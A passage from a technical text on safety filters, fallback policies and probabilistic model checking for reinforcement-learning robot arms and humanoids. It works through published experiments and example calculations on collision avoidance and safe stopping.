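4. If the sequence is safe, the robot carries out the command and the software stores the new fallback. Otherwise the robot carries out the next part of the fallback stored earlier.

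Suppose the software does this ten times a second while a policy drives the hand of the two-link arm straight at the obstacle at 0.5 m/s, starting 17 cm away. Each command moves the hand 5 cm, and braking at 5 m/s² takes another 2.5 cm. The software accepts the first command because stopping after it would leave a gap of 9.5 cm, and it accepts the second because stopping then would leave 4.5 cm. It rejects the third because the hand would hit the obstacle even if it braked right afterward. The hand brakes instead and stops 4.5 cm from the obstacle.

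The safety argument is by induction. At the start, standing still is a safe fallback. Suppose the software has a safe fallback stored at some step. If it accepts the next command, it has just checked that a new fallback is safe. If it rejects the command, the rest of the old fallback is still safe. Either way, it has a safe fallback at the next step, and therefore at every step after that.

The argument holds only if the real motion matches the prediction to within the safety distance, each check finishes before the next command is due, and obstacles behave as the check assumed. The fallback must also end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A stopped robot does not meet this condition if something can hit its arm or if it can fall over.

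The loop can also stall. In the example, the hand is at rest with a gap of 4.5 cm. Speeding up to 0.5 m/s and braking again takes 5 cm, so the software keeps rejecting that command, although it would accept a slower approach.

### Braking as the fallback

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, applied this loop to reaching with simulated industrial arms and with the arms of a simulated humanoid, ARMAR-6. Ten times a second, a neural network puts out a number u between −1 and 1 for each joint. Software converts it into the joint's next acceleration:

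a = a_min + ½(1 + u)(a_max − a_min)

The software recalculates the allowed acceleration range, a_min to a_max, at every step so that the joint can stay within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from then on. If the range is −4 to 2 rad/s², u = 0 gives the midpoint, −1 rad/s². As a joint nears the end of its travel, the range shrinks to accelerations that slow the joint in time. Even an untrained network therefore cannot break these limits.

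The software can handle joint limits one joint at a time, but collisions and torques depend on all the joints together. It therefore uses a physics engine to simulate each command followed by the fastest permitted stop. It rejects the command if any monitored gap falls below 1 cm. In some experiments it also rejects commands that would overload a motor.

The robots had eight seconds to reach as many random targets as possible. The table gives results for ARMAR-6 with a separate target for each arm, over 900 simulated episodes per row.

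| Policy | Targets per episode | Episodes with a collision | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands, no check | 0.07 | 75.0% | – |
| Trained and tested without the check | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Trained without it, tested with it | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and tested with it | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |
| Same, with rewards based on planned positions | 17.60 | 0% | 7.0% |

The check also prevented every collision when the commands were random, both for systems of up to three industrial arms and for a four-armed version of ARMAR-6 with 33 joints. However, the best ARMAR-6 policy came within 2.1 mm of a collision, although the required distance was 1 cm. Kiemel and Kröger explain that the software checks planned rather than actual positions, and only 100 times per simulated second. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 mm between checks, so the required distance should be larger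 for a fast arm.

For the torque tests, the researchers lowered the torque limits of an industrial arm by 40%. With only the collision check, the arm exceeded these limits in 52.3% of episodes. Adding the torque check eliminated the violations but reduced the number of targets reached from 8.90 to 8.20. For two arms, it reduced violations from 84.3% of episodes to zero and targets reached from 8.43 to 6.18. On ARMAR-6, the torque check alone also prevented collisions, because collisions produce large torques in the simulation.

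Together, the two checks took at most 4.2 seconds of computing per eight-second episode for ARMAR-6, but up to 12.9 seconds for the four-armed version, which is too slow for a physical robot. The team also ran a trained policy on one physical industrial arm. After training, they turned a monitor so that it blocked the target, and the arm stopped in front of the monitor. They did not test a physical humanoid, and the software had to know the shape and position of every obstacle.

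### Escaping from moving obstacles

A stopped arm cannot move out of the way of an approaching obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces braking with a second policy trained only to avoid collisions. This policy's reward increases with the robot's distance from moving and fixed obstacles and with the distance between the robot's own parts. Training starts from random arm positions and speeds, so the same escape policy can protect a robot during many tasks.

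They tested it in simulation with a space station and an asteroid in fixed orbits around the arm, with balls thrown from random directions, and with a person who reaches for random points and ignores the robot. The table shows the average time to collision when the task policy's commands are random.

| Fallback | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
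| Braking | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Escape policy, simulated 2 s ahead | over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Same, with all future motion known | over 2,000 s | 165 s | over 2,000 s |

The last two rows show how much depends on predicting the person's movement. The simulation has to predict where the hand is going, and a wrong prediction can make an escape look safe when it would end in a collision. Simulating three seconds ahead instead of two did not help, because the prediction gets worse with time. With the balls, even perfect prediction left a collision about every three minutes, because no part of the workspace is always clear of them.

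Simulating two seconds ahead also took between two and five times as long as the movement itself. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained "risk networks" to predict the probability of a collision under the escape policy. For training data, they started the escape policy from random states and recorded whether the robot collided. The robot switches to the escape policy when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Running all the networks takes less than a fifth of the available time.

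The risk estimates are less reliable than the simulation. Among the orbiting objects, the escape policy alone ran for more than 40,000 seconds without a collision when it started from a state where escape was possible. When a risk network controlled the switch to this policy during a reaching task, collisions occurred every 423 to 1,647 seconds on average. Nothing in this environment is random, so mistaken risk estimates probably caused most of these collisions.

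A lower threshold makes the arm somewhat safer. Next to the simulated person, one version of the arm reached 0.79 targets a second and collided every 96 seconds. With a lower threshold, it reached 0.49 targets a second and collided every 191 seconds. The number of targets reached per collision rose only from about 76 to 94, so much of the apparent gain came from working more slowly. At these rates, a three-second reach would end in a collision about 3% of the time with the higher threshold and 1.6% with the lower one. Both figures exceed the 1% limit in the earlier two-path example.

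The method still did better than OptLayer's quadratic program in a simplified version of the orbit test. Using a risk network, a trained arm collided once every 4,325 seconds, compared with once every 2,217 seconds using the quadratic program, and it reached more targets with the risk network. The team also demonstrated the method on a physical arm, but the orbiting objects were imaginary, so there was no error in sensing them.

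### Allowing for everything a person could do

The software can calculate everywhere a person could move before the robot stops, instead of guessing where they will move. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s and that a tracking system locates each joint within a known error. The software uses capsules to enclose everywhere each body part could reach, and does the same for the robot's planned motion. It accepts the motion if none of the person's capsules overlaps any of the robot's before the robot has stopped.

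The learned policy chooses a new intermediate pose every 200 milliseconds, and the safety software repeats its check every 4 milliseconds. The fallback brakes the arm along its current path, much harder than in normal operation. If the person backs away, the arm can resume the same path.

For the two-link arm at 0.5 m/s, such a check would require a gap of about 26 cm: 21 cm for the distance a person can cover during one cycle and the 0.1 s of braking, just under 3 cm for the hand's travel, and 2 cm for sensing error. At 0.1 m/s, 7 cm is enough, so the arm can keep working near a person by slowing down.

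In simulation, a six-joint arm moved to random poses beside a person whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. The trained arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the safety software, but was always at rest before any contact when the software was on. Both versions reached about 65% of their goals. In another 10% of episodes with the software on, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Most of the remaining episodes ran out of time because the person was blocking the goal.

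The guarantee assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, and the overlap test covers only people. The software checked for collisions with the table only at each intermediate pose, so it could miss a collision between poses.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to permit gentle contact while the arm is moving. The software checks whether the arm could trap a body part or would only push it away, then slows the arm until its kinetic energy at contact is below the injury limit for that case. The distinction is useful because, in an injury study the paper cites, a free impact had to be 5 to 20 times as fast as an impact on a trapped body part to cause serious skin damage. A robot reaching across a table will often face the more dangerous case, since its hand can trap a person's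 fingers against the table.

### Learning the worst future margin

Software can avoid simulating a fallback for every command if it already has a function that gives the outcome for each state. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle. The reachability value V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the robot switches to its fallback. If x′ is the next state under the fallback, then

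V(x) = min{m(x), V(x′)}

The worst margin from now on, V(x), is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come. If V(x) is negative, a collision will follow, even if the robot is not touching anything yet.

For a hand moving at speed v straight toward a fixed obstacle a distance d away, with braking of 5 m/s², the value is d − v²/10. At a distance of 10 cm, the value is 7.5 cm at 0.5 m/s, zero at 1 m/s and −4.4 cm at 1.2 m/s, when braking can no longer prevent the collision.

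This example has two variables, so a computer could also store V in a table. The joint angles and speeds of a 29-joint Unitree G1 add up to 58 variables, and a table with only ten values for each would need 10⁵⁸ entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V from simulated runs.

The equation causes a difficulty in training because it has many solutions. A network that put out −1 for every state would satisfy it wherever the margin is above −1, so nothing would correct its pessimism. The usual remedy, described by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability* (with the opposite sign), is to mix in some of the present margin:

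V(x) = (1 − γ)m(x) + γ min{m(x), V(x′)}

For γ below 1 there is only one solution, and it approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

Each update still covers only one step, so information about a collision reaches earlier states slowly, and any errors in the network spread with it. Chen and colleagues instead take the worst margin over a random number of steps, about 100 on average. The more steps they take, the less likely they are to use the network's own estimate of what happens afterward. On simulated and physical humanoids, this method predicted falls and collisions more accurately than one-step updates.

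A safety filter can use a learned value in several ways. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes two filters for a robotic hand. One switches to the fallback when a violation is imminent, and a smoother version uses the value as a barrier function. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter to choose the less harmful outcome when some violation is unavoidable. The induction proof does not automatically apply to any of these filters, because a network may be wrong in states that did not occur in training.

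### When stopping makes the robot fall

Suddenly locking a humanoid's joints can topple it, and so can cutting the power. If a 35 kg humanoid is moving 3 kg of arm forward at 2 m/s when its joints lock, the arm's momentum carries the whole body forward at 0.17 m/s. By a standard estimate, a body whose centre of mass is at height z and moves at speed v can come to rest only if its feet extend at least v√(z/9.81) ahead of that centre. For a height of 0.7 m, this is 4.6 cm. If the robot is leaning over a table with its centre of mass 4 cm behind its toes, it will tip over, because locked joints prevent it from taking a step or swinging its hips and arms to compensate. At an arm speed of 0.5 m/s, the required distance is only 1.1 cm, so a slow reach is much less risky.

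On a humanoid, the stopping functions that safety standards require have to move the body. Sun and colleagues simulated such a stop at moments throughout a task in which a G1 takes an object from a cart, carries it and puts it down. The stop brings the robot to a stable stance with its arms in a default posture, but ignores the surroundings. It led to a collision or a fall at about 29% of the sampled moments. Typically the legs stood still while the upper body struck something, and the risk was greatest during picking and placing. Retracing the arm's path would probably avoid many of these collisions if nothing had moved into the way.

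The team trained a network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot can stop while it is still safe to do so. They tested the network on states recorded in five new runs of the physical G1, simulating a stop from each state to check the prediction. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would often interrupt the task unnecessarily. In simulation, the share of unsafe states it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7% on high-friction floors, where hard braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet.

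The stopping policy in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* comes with two networks that decide whether to use it. One estimates the probability of success. The other learns a value that adds a goal to the earlier equation:

V(x) = min{m(x), max{r(x), V(x′)}}

Here m is positive while the robot is upright and high enough off the ground, and r is positive once it is nearly still. V is therefore positive only if the robot comes to rest before it falls. The robot attempts the stop if the stop has passed both networks' checks for five steps in a row. Otherwise it switches to a damped mode, in which it falls with less force than if the motors were still working to keep it upright, though the paper calls this fallback basic.

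In one simulated test, this rule approved only 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed, but rejected about 10% of those that would have succeeded. On unfamiliar human motions, a simpler rule that combined the two networks approved 18.5% of the failing stops. The team also tried 150 stops on the physical G1 during five motions, triggering each stop at a risky moment. Stops during the hardest motion failed 28 times out of 30, as predicted, while each of the other motions had one to three failures. These counts are uncertain because the team did not record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' output.

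For a reaching robot, the larger gap is that neither network accounts for obstacles. Their inputs exclude even the arm joint positions, because fall predictions were more reliable on new motions without them. A robot with its forearm inside a cupboard would need a separate collision check before making this stop.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, use a balancing policy as the fallback and train a network to predict whether that policy can steady the robot within three seconds. A second network measures how unfamiliar the current state is, and the robot treats very unfamiliar states as unsafe. To make fewer states unfamiliar, they also train an "explorer" that pushes the simulated robot towards states missing from the data. With the explorer, the monitor recognised 89% of recoverable states after hard pushes, up from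 67%.

With pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, a simulated walking G1 fell in 12.2% of trials without the monitor and in 8.9% with it. When the walking policy received very noisy sensor data and there were no pushes, the monitor reduced falls from 35.0% to 10.6% but interrupted 93% of the trials. Much of that reduction evidently came from the balancing policy. Feng and colleagues note that they have not calibrated the network's predictions.

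Under the hardest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted a fall an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The arm in the example could brake in just over a sixth of that time. A bystander who reacted instantly and walked away at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.93 m before the torso landed, less than the robot's height.

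## Whether to train with the safety filter switched on

Engineers can add a safety filter to a finished policy, train the policy with the filter and keep the filter on the robot, or train with the filter and remove it before deployment.

A policy trained without the filter learns from a robot that carries out every command exactly. If a filter later changes those commands, the robot ends up in situations that didn't occur in training, and it may stall or move jerkily. Training with the filter on lets the policy learn the effects of the corrections, so it can choose routes that don't need them. However, the policy may come to depend on the filter and never learn to avoid obstacles itself. If the filter is then removed, the robot may collide with them, and any safety guarantee is lost because the proof covers only filtered commands.

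### The cost of adding the filter late

Kiemel and Kröger's simulated ARMAR-6 arms reached 8% more targets, with far fewer commands replaced, when the braking check was also on during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) made a more detailed comparison using a small quadrotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than the permitted area, so following the path would take it over the limit, much as reaching for a cup close to a bottle takes the hand into the safety margin around the bottle. The filter simulated 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that still left the drone a safe way to continue.

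The table gives each version's average score in simulation, out of 250, over five training runs. The filtered versions also lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction's size, and started every episode in a state where the filter had a solution.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
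| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training lowered the unpenalised policy's score by about 10%. A modest penalty for violations during training recovered nearly half of that loss, leaving the policy less than 4 points behind the best policy trained with the filter. That gap is small compared with the spread of about 14 points in each average. The gap was also small on the physical drone, where a policy trained with a violation penalty and filtered only afterwards scored 311.7 out of 375, against 316.1 for the best policy trained with the filter. The clearest benefit of training with the filter in this experiment is therefore that violations almost disappeared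 during training.

When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the score of the policy with correction weight 1 collapsed. A weight of 10 restored the average score, but every version still violated the safety limits without the filter.

### Which command gets the credit

Reinforcement learning updates a policy from records of a state, a command, the reward and the next state. When a safety filter changes the command, the record can contain either the command the policy proposed or the one the filter produced. In the two-link example, the policy proposes moving towards the obstacle at 0.5 m/s and the filter reduces this to 0.167 m/s, so the reward can be attributed to either speed.

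Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, such as proximal policy optimisation, have to assign the reward to the proposed command, because their update uses the policy's probability of choosing it. Algorithms that can learn from other data, such as soft actor-critic, can assign the reward to either the proposed or the executed command. If they use the executed command, the network learns the value of moving at 0.167 m/s but nothing about higher speeds, which the robot never reaches.

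Crediting the proposed command has a different drawback. Proposals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 m/s all produce the same motion and reward, so the data don't favour the slower ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It probably explains why the drone policy failed without its filter.

The usual remedy is to penalise the correction:

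r′ = r − w‖v_π − v‖²

where v_π is the proposed command, v is the executed one and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 0.111 for proposing 0.5 m/s, 0.018 for 0.3 m/s and 0.001 for 0.2 m/s. The policy now has a reason to slow down, but that reason nearly vanishes close to the limit, so it can go on relying on small corrections. A large weight has its own cost, since random variation around a command near the limit also triggers the penalty. The policy then probably learns to stay well back, which would explain the lower drone score at weight 100.

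### Filter in the policy or in the environment

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a filter that picks the safe command nearest to the one the policy proposes. An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm stays unchanged and uses only the proposed commands and their consequences. Or the engineer can make the filter the last layer of the policy network, as in OptLayer, and training then calculates how each change in the proposed command would change the executed one.

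They prove that the best achievable result is the same either way. For algorithms that use a random policy and estimate only the value of states, even the individual updates are identical. The choice matters for deterministic policies. These improve by following the slope of a critic, a network that estimates the value of each command in each state.

When the safety filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals that lead to the same motion, so it would provide no gradient between them. If the filter is part of the policy instead, the filter itself removes that gradient. In the example, changing the forward proposal from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s leaves the executed command unchanged, so only the sideways part of the proposal affects the update. In a corner between two obstacles, the sideways part may have no effect either.

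When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the learned critic can leave enough slope for the policy to improve. When the filter is part of the policy, differentiating through it gives a slope of exactly zero, so aliasing, where different proposed commands become the same safe command, did more harm in experiments with this version. Adding a term to the training loss for the distance between proposed and executed commands let the policy version match or beat the environment version with its own penalty. The environment version is easier to build, so it is a sensible place to start. The proofs assume that the safe commands form a convex set, and they don't cover soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the G1 reaching policy.

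### When filtering costs no performance

Aliasing makes learning harder, but it doesn't necessarily lower the best result a robot can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a "perfect" filter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

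1. Whatever the policy proposes, the executed command keeps the robot in Ω*.
2. If the proposed command would keep the robot in Ω*, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. First, the state never leaves Ω* during training. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter on. Third, if the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible score in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best score of any policy that never fails. This holds because the first condition ensures that the filter blocks every unsafe command, and the second ensures that it leaves every safe command available.

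The theorem assumes that Ω* contains at least one state, that training starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the transition probabilities do not change over time. Ω* is empty if the requirement forbids all contact and a person can walk into the stationary arm of a robot that can't get out of the way. Designers can avoid this by permitting contact with a stationary arm, as Thumm and Althoff do.

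Real filters rarely meet both conditions. The barrier filter in the example fails the second. At 0.5 m/s the hand needs 2.5 cm to stop and has 10 cm left before the padded disc, yet the filter cuts its speed by two thirds. A policy trained with this filter can at best be optimal among the motions the filter allows. Neural-network filters can fail the first condition by passing an unsafe command.

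In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues found that a filter that relied on a learned value allowed some violations, while one that simulated a fallback ending in a stop allowed none in five training runs per task, with final scores that matched or exceeded those of ordinary training. A stopped car is in a known safe state, but a humanoid that has just frozen mid-reach may not be.

The theorem also does not cover the policy without its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in both training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

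### A learned filter for 29 joints

*FAITH* applies the train-and-keep approach to the whole body of a G1. Its filter is a network that corrects all 29 joint targets in one pass, with no optimisation problem to solve at run time. Training pushes the corrected command a towards the minimum of

‖a − a_π‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where a_π is the policy's proposal and δ is a margin. Q estimates how far any part of the robot will intrude into a protected region, at worst, if it takes command a and then does its best to stay out. The weight λ grows during training. If every command leads to an intrusion, a large λ makes the filter favour the shallowest one.

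The policy without a filter stayed out of protected regions in 80.37% of 4,096 simulated walks near them. With the learned filter, the figure was 99.95%, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered score. A simpler barrier filter on the walking speed, added late to the unfiltered policy, reached 99.71% with almost the same score. That is about 12 intrusions, compared with two for the learned filter.

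Unlike the humanoid tests, a smaller experiment with a simulated car separates the benefit of training with the filter from that of the filter itself. Training the policy without passing its commands through the filter reduced its score from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100% to 98.4%.

The simulated humanoid learned to fall away from the protected region when strong pushes made it lose its balance. The learned filter kept it out of the region in 85.5% of these trials, only slightly more than the 84.5% for the best barrier filter. Falling does not count as unsafe in these tests. The protected regions are infinitely tall, so a robot that stayed out of them could not reach over a table. The paper offers no formal guarantee, and its tests on the physical G1 are demonstrations without measured safety rates. The filter has to learn from unsafe examples, which limits this kind of training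 to simulation.

### Training with the filter, then removing it

CBF-RL aims for a policy that no longer needs its filter. During training, Yang and colleagues correct each command with the one-constraint formula given earlier, which is cheap enough for 4,096 simulations in parallel. They also add a barrier reward:

r_cbf = min(∇h·v_π + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_π − v‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest penalises the size of the correction. With σ = 0.5, proposing 0.5 m/s in the example gives −0.20 for the first term and −0.36 for the rest. Proposing 0.2 m/s gives −0.020 and −0.004. The first term therefore still pushes the policy towards the limit even when a squared penalty is close to zero.

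The team measured the effect of each part on a point robot crossing a plane with obstacles, in 1,000 random scenes.

| Training | Success with filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. Without the filter, nearly all the success comes from the barrier reward. The policy trained with both succeeded in 92.7% of scenes and the one trained with only the reward in 91.9%, a difference of eight scenes in 1,000 that could easily be chance. Under random disturbances the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the filter may make the policy somewhat more robust. Filtering also sped up learning and prevented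 violations during training. But removing the filter from the policy trained with both raised its failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 scenes, which is a strong reason to keep the filter wherever it can run.

In the humanoid experiments, a walking policy controls the 12 leg joints of a G1. One barrier keeps the robot away from obstacles, and another keeps the swinging foot from hitting the next stair. On hardware and without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, whereas with a policy trained without either addition, it caught its feet on them. The paper reports no collision rates for these tests.

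Yang and colleagues remove the filter because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. Limited computing power is the weaker reason for an arm, because Morton and colleagues' filters ran fast, though on a desktop computer. Noise affects both the policy and the filter, but a policy can learn to allow for it if training includes similar noise.

### Letting the policy make its own mistakes

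Filtered training has another weakness if the filter will later be removed. The robot practises only in states that the filter lets it reach, so it may never learn to recover from its own bad commands. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore executes the policy's own commands during training. It uses the filter only to calculate what the filter would have done, and the policy loses reward for differing from that. Breaking a constraint also shrinks the policy's positive rewards by up to 25%. Penalties keep their full size, because shrinking a collision penalty would increase the total reward for a dangerous command.

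Their barrier function is designed for moving obstacles:

h = v_x + λv_y² + μ

Here v_x is the speed at which the robot and obstacle move apart, v_y is their relative sideways speed, and λ and μ vary with the situation. If μ is 0.2 m/s and λ is 1 s/m, the robot may approach the obstacle at up to 0.2 m/s head-on, or at up to 0.45 m/s if it is also passing sideways at 0.5 m/s. A rule based on distance alone does not account for this sideways motion.

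In simulation, a G1 walked among 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. The new method reached 95% success after 114 million training steps. A version of CBF-RL that penalised only the most urgent obstacle took 277 million, and one that added up the penalties for all obstacles had reached 72.3% after 600 million. With obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s, neither CBF-RL version reached 95%. Park and colleagues adapted both CBF-RL versions themselves, and the methods also differ in how they handle rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from training without the filter.

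The physical G1 then walked among five pedestrians without a runtime filter and reached its goal without a collision. The barrier value briefly went negative three times. Twice, the laser-based tracking had mistaken a change in an obstacle's apparent size for movement, and once a pedestrian appeared to walk faster than any obstacle in training. A runtime filter would have reacted to the same false movements. The robot collides while it learns, so this method also needs a simulator.

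### What a test on reaching would need to show

All these results come from drones, cars, point robots and walking humanoids, except Kiemel and Kröger's, which come from robot arms. A walking robot can often stay well away from an obstacle, but a reach may have to end beside one. In the two-link example, the target lies only 5 cm outside the padded disc, where the filter limits the approach speed to 0.09 m/s. The filter would therefore often correct the arm near the end of a reach, and a correction penalty tuned for walking might teach the arm to stop short of the target.

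The walking filters in CBF-RL and DODGER also model the robot as just a disc or a single foot. A reaching policy has to keep the forearm and elbow clear of obstacles too, often with several constraints active at once. Aliasing removes the most information from the update in those cases.

A useful test would train the same arm policy in the four ways compared for CBF-RL and run each version with and without the filter. The scenes would include bottles right next to the cup, in positions training did not cover, and a second person reaching across the table. The team would need to count contacts anywhere on the arm, reaches that stall, and commands the filter changes. To justify removing the filter, the unfiltered policy would have to collide no more often than the filtered one, given the same camera errors and delays.

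## Checking a learned policy by probabilistic model checking: the iCub case

A robot can collide with an obstacle if its policy runs without a safety filter or if the filter finds no solution. Engineers need to know how likely a collision is before they put the policy on a robot. Probabilistic model checking calculates this probability from a model of the policy and the robot's surroundings. Pathak, Pulina and colleagues (2013) used it on the iCub, the humanoid from the curiosity experiments, in *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*. The robot had to learn to reach for objects close to obstacles.

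The robot learns in a simulator. Software then turns the learned policy into a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A model checker calculates the probability that the chain reaches a collision. If this is too high, a repair program makes the actions that lead to collisions less likely, and the model checker runs again. The whole process is automatic. The paper's abstract calls the repair "highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviors" but gives no collision rates. Later work by members of the group gives detailed figures for a simulated robot that moves across a grid.

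This line of work began with *Safe and effective learning* by Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010). In a companion paper, *Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints* (2010), the same team had a robot learn to defend its goal in air hockey against a person. The control system had to stay safe while the robot was learning, and the team reported that this requirement did not greatly worsen the robot's play.

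The later work uses probabilities because the policies are stochastic. In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues argue that changing the reward can make a robot more careful but cannot make unsafe actions arbitrarily unlikely. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014) adds that safety methods built into the learning produce deterministic policies, which are less flexible or effective in practice.

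For a choice between two paths, a deterministic policy is often good enough. Always taking the wide path leads to a collision in 0.5% of reaches, half the limit of 1%. But switching off random sampling after training does not always produce a policy that meets the limit. A policy that takes the close path 60% of the time collides in 6.2% of reaches. Without sampling, it would take the close path every time and collide in 10%.

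### From policy to Markov chain

A model checker needs a finite list of states, but the iCub's joints move continuously. Pathak and colleagues therefore split control into two levels. They wrote the low-level motion controller by hand, modelling it on human arm movements, and the robot learned only which discrete action to take next.

In state s, the policy chooses action a with probability π(s, a), and the action leads to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The chain combines the two:

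P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(s, a) p(s′ | s, a)

The policy gives the first factor. Engineers can estimate the second by counting outcomes in the simulator. If 100 of 1,000 reaches along the close path ended in a collision, the estimate is 0.1.

For a policy that takes the close path 20% of the time, the chain has five states and these transitions:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Close path | 0.2 |
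| Start | Wide path | 0.8 |
| Close path | Collision | 0.1 |
| Close path | Arrived | 0.9 |
| Wide path | Collision | 0.005 |
| Wide path | Arrived | 0.995 |

The policy determines only the first two rows. The other four describe the arm and its surroundings, so a repair cannot change them.

### Stating the limit and solving for the probability

Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, in *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, propose adding safety requirements to a Markov decision process in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. In this notation, a collision probability of at most 0.01 is

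P≤0.01 [F collision]

F means "eventually", so the formula covers a collision at any time after the start. It is a special case of the PCTL operator U, which means "until". Writing "true U≤³⁰⁰ collision" inside the brackets instead would count only collisions within 300 steps, which is one three-second reach if the chain moves once per command.

A robot that never moves satisfies the collision formula, so the engineer also needs a formula for success:

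P≥0.9 [¬collision U arrived]

This requires the hand to arrive, without colliding first, in at least 90% of reaches.

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, give the equations that a model checker solves. Let p_s be the probability of an eventual collision from state s. It is 1 if s is the collision state and 0 if the chain cannot reach a collision from s. For every other state,

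p_s = Σ P(s, s′) p_s′

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In the example, p is 0.1 on the close path and 0.005 on the wide path, so at the start

p = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.024

The policy therefore breaks the limit, with about 24 collisions in 1,000 reaches.

With so few states, adding up the paths by hand gives the same answer. The equations become necessary when the chain contains loops. If one in ten collision-free reaches misses the cup and the robot starts again, there are infinitely many ways to collide, because the robot may miss any number of times first. There is still only one equation for the starting state:

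p = 0.024 + 0.976 × 0.1 × p

Its solution is p = 0.0266.

PRISM and MRMC, the two general-purpose model checkers the group used, solve such systems automatically. PRISM can also treat the choice of action as open and find the policy with the highest probability of an event. In the example, the highest possible collision probability is 0.1 and the lowest is 0.005. The lowest value is worth calculating before any repair because if the limit were 0.004, no mixture of the two paths could meet it, and the engineer would have to give the robot a safer action.

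### Finding the paths responsible

A counterexample shows an engineer what to change, which the total collision probability of 0.024 does not. A counterexample is a set of paths that end in a collision and whose combined probability exceeds the limit. In the example, the probability of choosing the close path and then colliding is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020. This exceeds the limit of 0.01, so this path alone is a counterexample. The wide path contributes only 0.004.

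The iCub work used a third tool, COMICS, to find counterexamples. Pathak and colleagues say that a counterexample can guide the repair under mild assumptions, such as the chain having no loops. That assumption doesn't hold if the robot tries again after missing the cup.

Reducing the share of reaches that take the close path from 20% to 5% gives

p = 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00975

which meets the limit. If the robot tries again after one in ten collision-free reaches, however, the same policy has a collision probability of 0.0108 and fails. The engineer has to decide whether the limit applies to each attempt or to the whole task of fetching the cup.

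### The greedy repair algorithm

An earlier repair method expresses the collision probability as a formula in the probabilities that may change, then searches for the smallest change that meets the limit. If q is the share of reaches that take the close path, the formula is 0.005 + 0.095q, and the search would stop at q = 0.053, the share calculated earlier. In a larger chain, the formula becomes a ratio of very long polynomials. In experiments by Pathak and colleagues, this method failed even on very small systems.

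Their own method makes one small change at a time:

1. Calculate the collision probability from every state, and stop if the value at the start is within the limit.
2. Find the most probable path from the start to a collision.
3. Look along it for a state whose probabilities can still change. If there is none, try the next most probable path, and stop if no path has one.
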